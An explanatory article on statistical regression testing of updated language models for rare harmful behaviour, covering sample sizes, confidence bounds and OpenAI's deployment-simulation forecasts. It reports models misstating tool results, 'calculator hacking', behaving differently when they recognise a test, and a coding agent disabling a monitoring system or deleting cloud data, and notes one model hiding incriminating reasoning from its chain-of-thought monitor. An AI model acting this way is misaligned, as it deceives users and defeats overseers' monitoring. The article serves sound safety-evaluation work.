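# Testing updated AI models for rare new harmful behaviour: sample sizes and statistical power

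## What a regression test for rare behaviour measures

A regression test for a language model compares an updated version with the one it would replace, to find out whether the update has made some behaviour worse. The term comes from software engineering, where programmers rerun old tests after each change to check that nothing has broken. One run is usually enough for ordinary software, because the same input gives the same output. A language model can respond differently to the same input each time, so its regression test has to be statistical.

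The *baseline version* is the model now in use, and the *candidate version* is the updated model that may replace it. A developer collects outputs from both, and a *grader* decides whether each output shows the harmful behaviour. The grader may be a person, a program or another language model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines a grader in its engineering guidance as logic that scores some aspect of performance. The *behaviour rate* is the share of outputs that show the behaviour, over a stated population of prompts. A *regression* is a harmful behaviour that the candidate shows more often than the baseline, or shows for the first time.

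A regression here is a change in how often a behaviour occurs, not a change in a single reply. An update can raise a model's average score and still turn some right answers into wrong ones, which are called negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies these flips by taking one reply per question from each version with the randomness switched off. With the randomness on, a flip on a single prompt is weak evidence of a regression, because two replies from the same unchanged model can differ in the same way.

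### Two sources of randomness

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and "greedy" decoding always takes the most likely one. When tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can produce 9,999 harmless replies and then a harmful one. A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a single sampled reply to it shows the behaviour.

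Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested how much harmful behaviour is missed when a model is judged on a single reply to each request. They gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. More sampling also changed how models ranked. A Llama model answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more after 1,000 draws per request.

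These counts are sensitive to grader errors. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would by itself mark about 63% of the requests. Olmo's low figure suggests that the grader's error rate was lower than that, at least on Olmo's replies. Every request in the benchmark was harmful, so the percentages don't directly measure how the models behave on ordinary traffic.

For ordinary traffic the relevant quantity is an average. Write $p(x)$ for the elicitation probability of prompt $x$. The behaviour rate is then

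$$r = \operatorname{E}_x[p(x)],$$

the mean of $p(x)$ over the population of prompts. Quite different faults can have the same rate. Suppose $r$ is 1 in 10,000. The fault could be spread evenly, so that every prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Or it could be concentrated, so that one prompt in 10,000 produces the behaviour every time and the rest never do. A tester who sends 10,000 different prompts once each has a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour in either case. A tester who picks one prompt and samples it 10,000 times still has a 63% chance of catching the evenly spread fault, but only 1 chance in 10,000 of catching the concentrated one.

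Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, names the two kinds of chance at work here. Prediction noise comes from the different answers a model gives to one question, and data noise from which questions happened to land in the sample. Their variances add up to the total. If a reply scores 1 when it shows the behaviour and 0 when it does not, Wang's decomposition becomes

$$r(1-r) = \operatorname{Var}_x[p(x)] + \operatorname{E}_x[p(x)(1-p(x))],$$

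with data noise as the first term on the right and prediction noise as the second. For the evenly spread fault all of the variance is prediction noise; for the concentrated fault all of it is data noise. The practical consequence is that extra replies to the same prompts reduce only the prediction noise. To reduce the data noise a tester needs more prompts.

Switching off the randomness does not help much. Wang calls fixing the random seed or lowering the temperature brittle, because it works only on the exact same model, and a candidate is a different model. Lowering the temperature also shifts the average, so the tester measures a rate that users at the normal setting will not experience.

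How much data noise matters depends on what the developer wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions. A developer interested only in the fixed questions can ignore data noise. But most harm after release comes from prompts that were not in any test set, so a regression test has to estimate how the model behaves over the wider universe, and its error bars have to include both kinds of noise.

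### Rates against usage volume

A behaviour that seems negligibly rare in a test can still cause many incidents in use, because the expected number of incidents is the behaviour rate multiplied by the number of replies. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that an evaluation may cover thousands of examples, while a deployed model may process billions of queries a day.

| Behaviour rate | Expected incidents per day at 1 million replies | Expected incidents per day at 1 billion replies |
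|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 (one every ten days) | 100 |

These are averages, so individual days will vary. If incidents average one a day, any given day has about a 37% chance of having none.

The right-hand column is, if anything, low for the largest services. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* reported that ChatGPT users were sending 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. That fits an OpenAI figure, relayed by Search Engine Journal, of 18 billion messages a week from 700 million weekly users in July 2025. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reported that Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, put the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion in early November 2026. If each user still sends as many messages as in 2025, the daily volume is now around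 4.4 billion, though this extrapolation could be too high or too low. It also covers the whole service, and a single model version handles only part of the traffic.

Some measured rates show where real updates fall in the table. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues graded samples of real ChatGPT conversations from successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking models. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 replies. Extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, which at a billion replies a day would mean 20,000 incidents a day instead of 1,000. The whole study covered about 1.3 million conversations, so the lower extremism rate, one in a million, may rest on only one or two cases. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, though both rates are clearly small.

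Even large tests cannot measure very rare behaviours. The method of Williams and colleagues uses the candidate model to regenerate the next reply in real past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion replies a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day.

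### A missed regression

Suppose the baseline shows a harmful behaviour once in 100,000 replies and the candidate once in 10,000, a tenfold regression. The developer draws 1,000 replies from each version, on independently chosen prompts, and the grader makes no mistakes. The chance that the candidate's 1,000 replies are all clean is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905.$$

The developer therefore sees no harmful reply from the candidate about nine times in ten. The baseline's sample will almost certainly contain none either, so the two versions will look the same. After release, at a million replies a day, harmful replies will rise from about 10 a day to about 100.

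The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a regression of a given size. If the developer treats a single harmful reply from the candidate as an alarm, the test above has a power of about 9.5% against this regression. With 10,000 replies the power would be 63%, and with 30,000 it would be 95%. But with 30,000 replies, a candidate no worse than the baseline would also set off the alarm in about 26% of tests. A test that keeps false alarms rare and still catches real regressions needs an even larger sample.

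From 1,000 clean replies, a standard calculation gives an upper bound on the candidate's rate of about 3 in 1,000, at a *confidence level* of 95%. The confidence level is how often the calculation would give a bound that holds if the test were repeated many times, not the chance that this particular bound is right. In the example, the true rate is 1 in 10,000, so the bound holds but is thirty times that rate. At a million replies a day, the bound would allow up to about 3,000 daily incidents.

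### Three questions that need different tests

A developer with test results might ask how high the candidate's rate of harmful replies could be, whether it is higher than the baseline's, or whether the candidate can be certified as no worse. These are different questions, though people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the others. Suppose that a test samples 10,000 replies from each version and finds one harmful reply from the baseline and three from the candidate.

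The upper bound on the candidate's rate, at 95% confidence, is then about 7.8 in 10,000. This calculation does not use the baseline. The candidate gave three harmful replies and the baseline gave one, but if the two rates were equal, the candidate would still give at least three of the four about 31% of the time, so this difference is not evidence of a regression. Certification needs a *margin*, the largest worsening that the developer will accept, fixed before the test. With a margin of 1 in 10,000, the candidate fails because the data are far from ruling out a larger worsening (the observed one is already 2 in 10,000).

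So the developer has found no regression but still cannot certify the candidate, because the burden of proof differs. In a comparison, the developer assumes that nothing has got worse unless there is strong evidence that it has. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for regression tests of AI agents, takes "no regression" as its null hypothesis and reports a regression only if the drop in the pass rate is both statistically significant and larger than a preset minimum. In certification, the developer starts by assuming that the candidate is unacceptably worse. A small sample therefore makes it easier for a candidate to pass a comparison but harder for it to be certified.

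*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) uses a simulation to compare two rules for releasing an updated model. The simulation divides the model's tasks into 32 groups, or slices, with 512 observations in each. The simulated candidate was better than the old model on 31 slices and worse on one, by slightly more than the permitted loss. It was released in 99.7% of trials when the rule was to release any candidate for which no test had detected harm, and in 2.6% when the rule required positive evidence of acceptable performance on every slice.

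The case is deliberately hard. The loss was 0.022 against a permitted 0.020, and no test of that size could have detected such an excess reliably. A developer who tests for rare harm with too few samples is in the same situation, and the absence of an alarm is then almost no evidence of safety. The stricter rule also has a drawback, since the more slices a candidate must pass, the more often an acceptable one fails. For a certification test, power means the probability of passing an acceptable candidate, and increasing it also requires more samples.

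Answering the three questions takes quite different numbers of replies. The table below assumes a behaviour with a rate near 1 in 10,000, a 5% chance of a wrong alarm, bound or certificate, and 80% power in the two tests that involve both versions. The comparison figure comes from the sample-size formula in *AgentAssay*, and the certification figure comes from a similar calculation.

| Question | Example of a useful result | Replies needed |
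|---|---|---|
| How high could the candidate's rate be? | It is below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000, all of them clean |
| Is it higher than the baseline's? | The test detects a doubling, from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | About 185,000 from each version |
| Can the candidate be certified as no worse? | The test rules out a worsening of more than 1 in 20,000, when both versions are in truth at 1 in 10,000 | About 495,000 from each version |

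All three figures assume independent replies and an error-free grader, but real tests have neither. Certification doesn't always need the most replies of the three, because the number it needs depends heavily on the margin. A developer willing to accept an increase of 1 in 10,000, twice the margin in the table, would need about 124,000 replies from each version, fewer than for the comparison.

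## Choosing the prompts: simulating deployment before release

The sample sizes given so far assume that test prompts come from the same population as the prompts the model will meet in use. This matters because a bound on a behaviour rate holds only for the population that supplied the prompts. Suppose that a developer's staff write 30,000 test questions, that these represent well the kinds of request that make up 60% of real traffic, and that the candidate answers all of them harmlessly. At 95% confidence, the rate on those kinds of request is below 1 in 10,000. The overall rate, however, is

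$$r = 0.6\,r_{\text{covered}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{uncovered}},$$

and the test gives no information about the second term. Another million questions of the same kinds would tighten the bound on the first term and leave the second where it was.

The choice of prompts can change the measured rate of harmful behaviour by orders of magnitude. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives results for two sets of prompts. On deliberately difficult prompts, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's replies broke the harassment policy. On prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated the share at 0.056%, about 300 times lower. Only the second rate can sensibly be multiplied by the number of daily replies to forecast incidents.

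### Handwritten, adversarial and representative prompts

Many safety tests use prompts that people or other language models write for the purpose. These prompts let developers test for severe behaviours that rarely occur in ordinary use. Developers can't infer the failure rate in ordinary use from the failure rate on such a test, because nobody knows how often users send similar prompts. The prompts also cover only the harms their writers thought of.

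Developers can also collect real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, as OpenAI does for the "Challenging Prompts" results in its system cards. A set like this produces many failures from few prompts and shows whether a candidate still has known weaknesses. But it can make comparisons between versions misleading. Suppose two versions each fail on 1% of all prompts, but on unrelated ones, and the test set is built from the older version's failures. The older version will fail on the whole set and the newer one on about 1% of it, so the newer version will look a hundred times safer even though the two are equally safe. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the older models score worse on a set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), and OpenAI notes that this is expected because attackers designed the prompts against earlier models.

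A uniform sample of real traffic avoids both problems. The share of bad replies in it directly estimates how often the behaviour occurs, and the sample can expose faults that nobody thought to look for. However, it takes many prompts to catch rare behaviour this way. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 replies, 100,000 prompts will yield one case on average, whereas a well-chosen adversarial set might yield dozens.

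### How a deployment simulation works

Before release, the candidate has no traffic of its own to sample. Deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI, borrows the baseline's traffic instead. It has six steps:

1. The developer samples user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the baseline. For each message it keeps the conversation up to that point, called the prefix, and discards everything after it.
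2. The candidate writes a new reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, then freezes the grader's instructions for every behaviour on it.
5. The grader labels the replies, and the share that shows each behaviour becomes the forecast of its rate after release.
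6. After release, the developer runs the same grader on the candidate's real traffic and compares the results with the forecasts.

The method replaces only one reply per conversation, but in reality a user would react to the candidate's reply, and the conversation might go differently. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

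The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the study forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. GPT-5 Thinking was the grader throughout.

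This sample includes only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, traffic from outside software that calls the models, and conversations with file attachments. The simulation would therefore miss a fault that appears only when users upload files, however large the sample.

### How accurate the forecasts were

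The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the most demanding test, because Williams and colleagues registered them publicly before looking at the outcomes. They filed the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. On April 20, after the release but before inspecting the production data, they filed a second set from an improved pipeline. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. OpenAI reports that the median forecast across all three models was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

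The most useful thing a regression test can predict is whether a rate will rise or fall. The study compared simulation with the Challenging Prompts on the nine kinds of harmful content that both covered. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the right direction in 12 (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods disagreed. Three of those five concerned extremism, where the Challenging Prompts had elicited no violations from any of the four versions and so could not detect a change.

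Across all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate hardly changed, simulation was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts 16 times. Before releasing the candidate, a developer cannot know which rates will change a lot, so 20 out of 27 is a fairer guide than 92% to how much to trust a single forecast, though mistakes about small changes matter less.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

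| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance on the model | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting facts that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

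In the first row, lying about tools tripled and the forecast was almost exact, which is what a developer would hope for. The last row shows the study's worst failure, the forecast for *calculator hacking*, in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool and then acts as though it had looked something up online. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled.

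Seven of the 20 behaviours became more common by a factor of about 1.5 or more, and the forecasts were too low for all seven. For three of them (calculator hacking, emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusional or manic beliefs), the forecast was below even GPT-5.2's rate. Some underestimation is to be expected when the largest rises are picked out afterwards, but a developer who uses the forecasts to warn of such rises should still allow for it.

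Overall, simulation was no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous version. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the counts they later observed. Simulation scored better than the no-change forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The test of whether it was better overall gave a p-value of 0.66. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the method has no real advantage, so a convincing one would be close to zero.) The main reason is that many rates barely moved between the two versions, so assuming no change was already accurate for them. Simulation was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but on only 3 of the other 9.

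The old rate still cannot replace testing, because a forecast of no change can never reveal a regression. In the study, forecast and measured rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others in every version, so even a method that could not predict any change might produce a high correlation.

The evidence that simulation gives better rate estimates than the Challenging Prompts is also weaker than it first appears. To turn results on those prompts into rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each behaviour, relating earlier models' scores on the prompts to their rates in production. With the forecasts of April 20, simulation's estimates were clearly better (p = 0.006). Williams and colleagues later found a mistake in how they had calculated the estimates from the Challenging Prompts. Correcting it improved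 those estimates, and the p-value rose to 0.047. They say that the corrected result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

The study offers less evidence on whether the audit step can find new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period. The audit found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1's deployment, but this is one retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour. GPT-5.4 provided no second test, because they saw no new kind of misbehaviour in its real traffic above their preregistered threshold of about 3 in 100,000.

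### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users of the new version send different prompts. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on its own traffic after release. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate when model $X$ replies to prefixes from model $Y$'s conversations, and $r(X)$ for the rate in $X$'s real deployment. The ratio of forecast to reality then splits into two factors:

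$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}.$$

The numerator and denominator of the first factor on the right use the same model and source of conversations, so a value other than 1 points to the environment. In the second factor, they differ only in the source of the prefixes. The two factors can also offset each other. If a poor environment halves a rate and a shift in prompts doubles it, the forecast will be correct only by chance.

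The largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking, came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict its users. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the production one, and say they have since fixed this.

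Simulating deployment is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and the files will have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. The study therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. This simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services. The study then had another model compare pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean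 that it could not tell the runs apart.

Simulating the baseline as well, and comparing the two simulations, can reduce the effect of an imperfect environment. If the environment distorts both versions' rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels out, but the factors may differ. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI saw an apparent increase in fabricated facts and suspected that its process for removing personal details from conversations was causing false positives, possibly more for one version than for the other.

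The second factor, the change in prompts, was modest in these deployments but may not stay so, because events, seasons and new features change what users ask. Williams and colleagues found that the typical behaviour rate varied more from week to week within a deployment than from one deployment to the next, although the models' standing instructions also changed over those weeks, which complicates the comparison. They suggest taking prefixes from the most recent traffic, and warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

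### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only the developer has recent private traffic. To see what an outside auditor could do without it, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, published with users' consent. They regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave worse 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

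An outsider usually can't read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) either, and the grader relies on it to spot deception. Without the chain of thought, the average error on deception-like behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI also ran the older o3 and GPT-5 through WildChat.

These results are good enough for an auditor to learn roughly which failures are common and which are rare, but a regression test has to determine which of two versions is worse. An auditor who is right about that 64% of the time will be wrong in more than a third of comparisons. A sample of 100,000 public conversations would also contain only a handful of cases of extremist content, which occurred in fewer than 5 of every 100,000 replies in all four GPT-5 deployments. The WildChat conversations came from ChatGPT users, so they may predict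 the behaviour of other companies' models less well.

### Whether the model can recognise a test

A bound from test prompts applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and the measured rate of harmful behaviour will then be too low, however large the sample. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this *evaluation awareness* in GPT-5.2, comparing real traffic, simulated traffic and traditional tests of alignment, coding and mathematics.

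| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model's reasoning considers how it will be graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The first row shows that the model can tell a traditional test from real use when asked, often from obvious cues such as an exam-style question. It does not show that the model was thinking about this while it replied, or that it acted differently as a result. The other two rows come closer to showing these things, and their high figures are mostly from alignment tests, where a change in behaviour would distort the measurement most. On all three measures, simulated traffic was close to real traffic.

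Evaluation awareness probably does not explain why the Challenging Prompts are such poor predictors of changes. Those prompts also come from real conversations, and they were not among the traditional tests in this comparison.

Simulated traffic may be losing some of this advantage with newer models, at least in coding work. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a simulation of 54,218 internal Codex tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the baseline and GPT-6 Astra as the candidate. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without permission, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a difference too large to be explained by chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models.

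OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had shown such awareness, and Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags. This controls only for awareness that a model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, which the monitor reads to identify misbehaviour. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

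### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has published forecasts of this kind for several later models. In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, it still called the pipeline experimental and warned of significant biases, but by July it was more confident. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same ChatGPT traffic, using Fisher's exact test, a standard test for a difference between two proportions, to separate real changes from chance variation. Four changes were statistically significant. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while harmful mental health responses, concealed uncertainty and false claims of completed work fell.

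OpenAI set the test's false-alarm rate at 10% per behaviour and did not adjust for the number of behaviours tested. If the list still had about 20 behaviours, one or two might have appeared to change when nothing had. The simulation also showed no calculator hacking. That alone would be weak reassurance after the 21-fold error for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI had changed the pipeline since then. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise.

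The last step of the method, checking forecasts against real traffic, has proved hard to sustain. OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the pipeline too much since making them. It was able to make a rough check of one forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. A simulation of internal coding work indicated that Sol would take severe misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored Sol's real internal use.

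Forecasts from ChatGPT traffic have not become standard. The model-safety section of the GPT-6 Astra card reports results on challenging prompts but no such forecast. The same section of OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has no forecast either. The Astra card's simulation of coding tasks covers a different population from ChatGPT traffic, and OpenAI cautions against reading it as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

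### Failures too rare for a uniform sample

Even a faithful simulation can reveal only failures that occur on the sampled prefixes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one case.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of the method could deliberately oversample risky conversations and correct for the bias afterwards. That would help with rare failures that past conversations can trigger, but not with failures that arise only when people use a new ability, such as a tool that the baseline lacked. No past conversation would contain a prompt that triggers such a failure, so they recommend continuing to invest in other tests for these risks.

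## How many samples bound the rate of one version

Before comparing the candidate with the baseline, a developer can calculate an upper bound on the candidate's own rate of harmful behaviour. Even if a test finds no harmful replies, which is the best possible result, the true rate may be above zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses the same difficulty in medicine and elsewhere, with examples such as an airline that has never had a fatal accident.

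The calculations below assume that the prompts are a random sample of the traffic of interest, as in a deployment simulation, and that the grader makes no mistakes. They also start by assuming that the replies are independent, which is false when a developer samples the same prompts repeatedly.

### A sample with no harmful replies

If the behaviour rate is $r$, the chance that $n$ independent replies are all clean is $(1-r)^n$. This chance shrinks as $r$ rises, so a clean sample is evidence against high rates. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

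$$(1-r)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3.0$ and $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$ when $r$ is small. Equivalently, $n$ clean replies put the upper bound at about $3/n$. For 99% confidence, $\ln 0.01 \approx -4.6$ takes the place of $\ln 0.05$, and the developer needs about $4.6/r$ replies.

This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought to doctors' attention in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The approximation is good even for small samples. With 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14% (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*). Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel.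 The upper bound on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100 depending on the series, so some of these series provided very little evidence of safety.

| Rate to rule out | Clean replies needed, 95% confidence | Clean replies needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 461,000 |
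| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | about 46 million |

Each tenfold reduction in the rate requires ten times as many replies, while going from 95% to 99% confidence adds only about half.

The table gives the smallest sample that could support each bound, and a good candidate will often fail a test of that size. Suppose the developer wants to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and the true rate is 1 in 50,000, a fifth of that limit. A sample of 30,000 replies will contain at least one harmful reply 45% of the time. A larger test that tolerates a few harmful replies gives such a candidate a better chance of passing.

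### A sample with a few harmful replies

The *Clopper–Pearson bound*, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934, extends the rule to samples that contain harmful replies. If $k$ of $n$ replies are harmful, the 95% upper bound is the rate $u$ at which a sample would contain $k$ or fewer harmful replies only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

The rule of three comes from this equation with $k = 0$. The table gives approximate solutions for large samples, next to the Jeffreys bound, a Bayesian alternative.

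| Harmful replies found | Clopper–Pearson bound | Jeffreys bound | Replies needed for a Clopper–Pearson bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.9/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 3.9/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 5.5/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7.0/n | 77,500 |

A developer who plans for 77,500 replies and accepts up to three harmful ones has the same protection against a bad candidate as a developer who requires 30,000 replies with no harmful ones. But a candidate with a true rate of 1 in 50,000 passes the larger test 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the smaller test.

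The developer has to choose the sample size before seeing the results. Suppose the developer plans to pass a candidate after 30,000 clean replies, but finds one harmful reply and extends the test to 47,400 replies in the hope of finding no more. A candidate whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would have passed the original test 5% of the time. Allowing the extension raises this to 7.6%, and allowing a second extension to 63,000 replies raises it to 9.4%.

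A release decision should rest on the upper bound, not the observed rate. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a customer-support model that must keep serious failures below 2.5% of conversations. In a test, the observed failure rate is 1.8%, with a 95% upper bound of 2.9%. Because the upper bound exceeds 2.5%, the evidence does not support accepting the model, but it does not prove that the model fails the requirement.

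### What the two kinds of bound mean

The Clopper–Pearson bound guarantees its confidence level whatever the true rate is, but it does not assign a probability to the rate itself.

A Bayesian bound gives the probability that the rate lies below it. The developer starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before the test, and updates it with the data. Under the updated distribution, the rate has a 95% probability of lying below the 95% bound. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for someone who claims little prior knowledge. It is the beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, and after $k$ harmful replies out of $n$ it becomes a beta distribution with parameters $k+\tfrac12$ and $n-k+\tfrac12$.

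For a clean sample, the Jeffreys bound is about a third lower than the Clopper–Pearson bound, but the guarantee no longer holds for every true rate. If the true rate is just above $1.9/n$, about 15% of tests will produce a clean sample and so a bound that is too low. A uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives almost exactly the Clopper–Pearson figures.

Priors meant to express ignorance can thus disagree, and Winkler and colleagues found that they disagree most when no events have occurred. They considered a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The uniform prior gives an upper bound of 1.8%, the Jeffreys prior gives about 1.1%, and other symmetric priors can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler and colleagues recommend using real prior knowledge instead. The old agent had caused reactions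 in 0.15% of patients, so they took that as the expected risk of the new one and assumed a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. With this prior, the upper bound after the 167 patients was 0.11%.

This example closely resembles a model update, and its prior is stronger than it looks. The beta distribution fitted to the two assumptions gives about a two-thirds chance, before any patient has received the new agent, that the agent's risk is below one in a million. Most of the improvement in the bound comes from that belief. A developer who reports a Bayesian bound should therefore publish the prior and show how the bound changes under other reasonable priors.

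Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as if it were a best estimate. One of them had a daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 newborns had tested negative. When they used the rule of three's upper bound for the test's false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder came out at about 2%. With their best estimate of that rate, it was about 5%, so the "conservative" choice had understated her risk. A similar problem can arise in a regression test if a developer uses the upper bound on the baseline's rate as the limit for the candidate, because a noisier measurement of the baseline then makes the test easier to pass.

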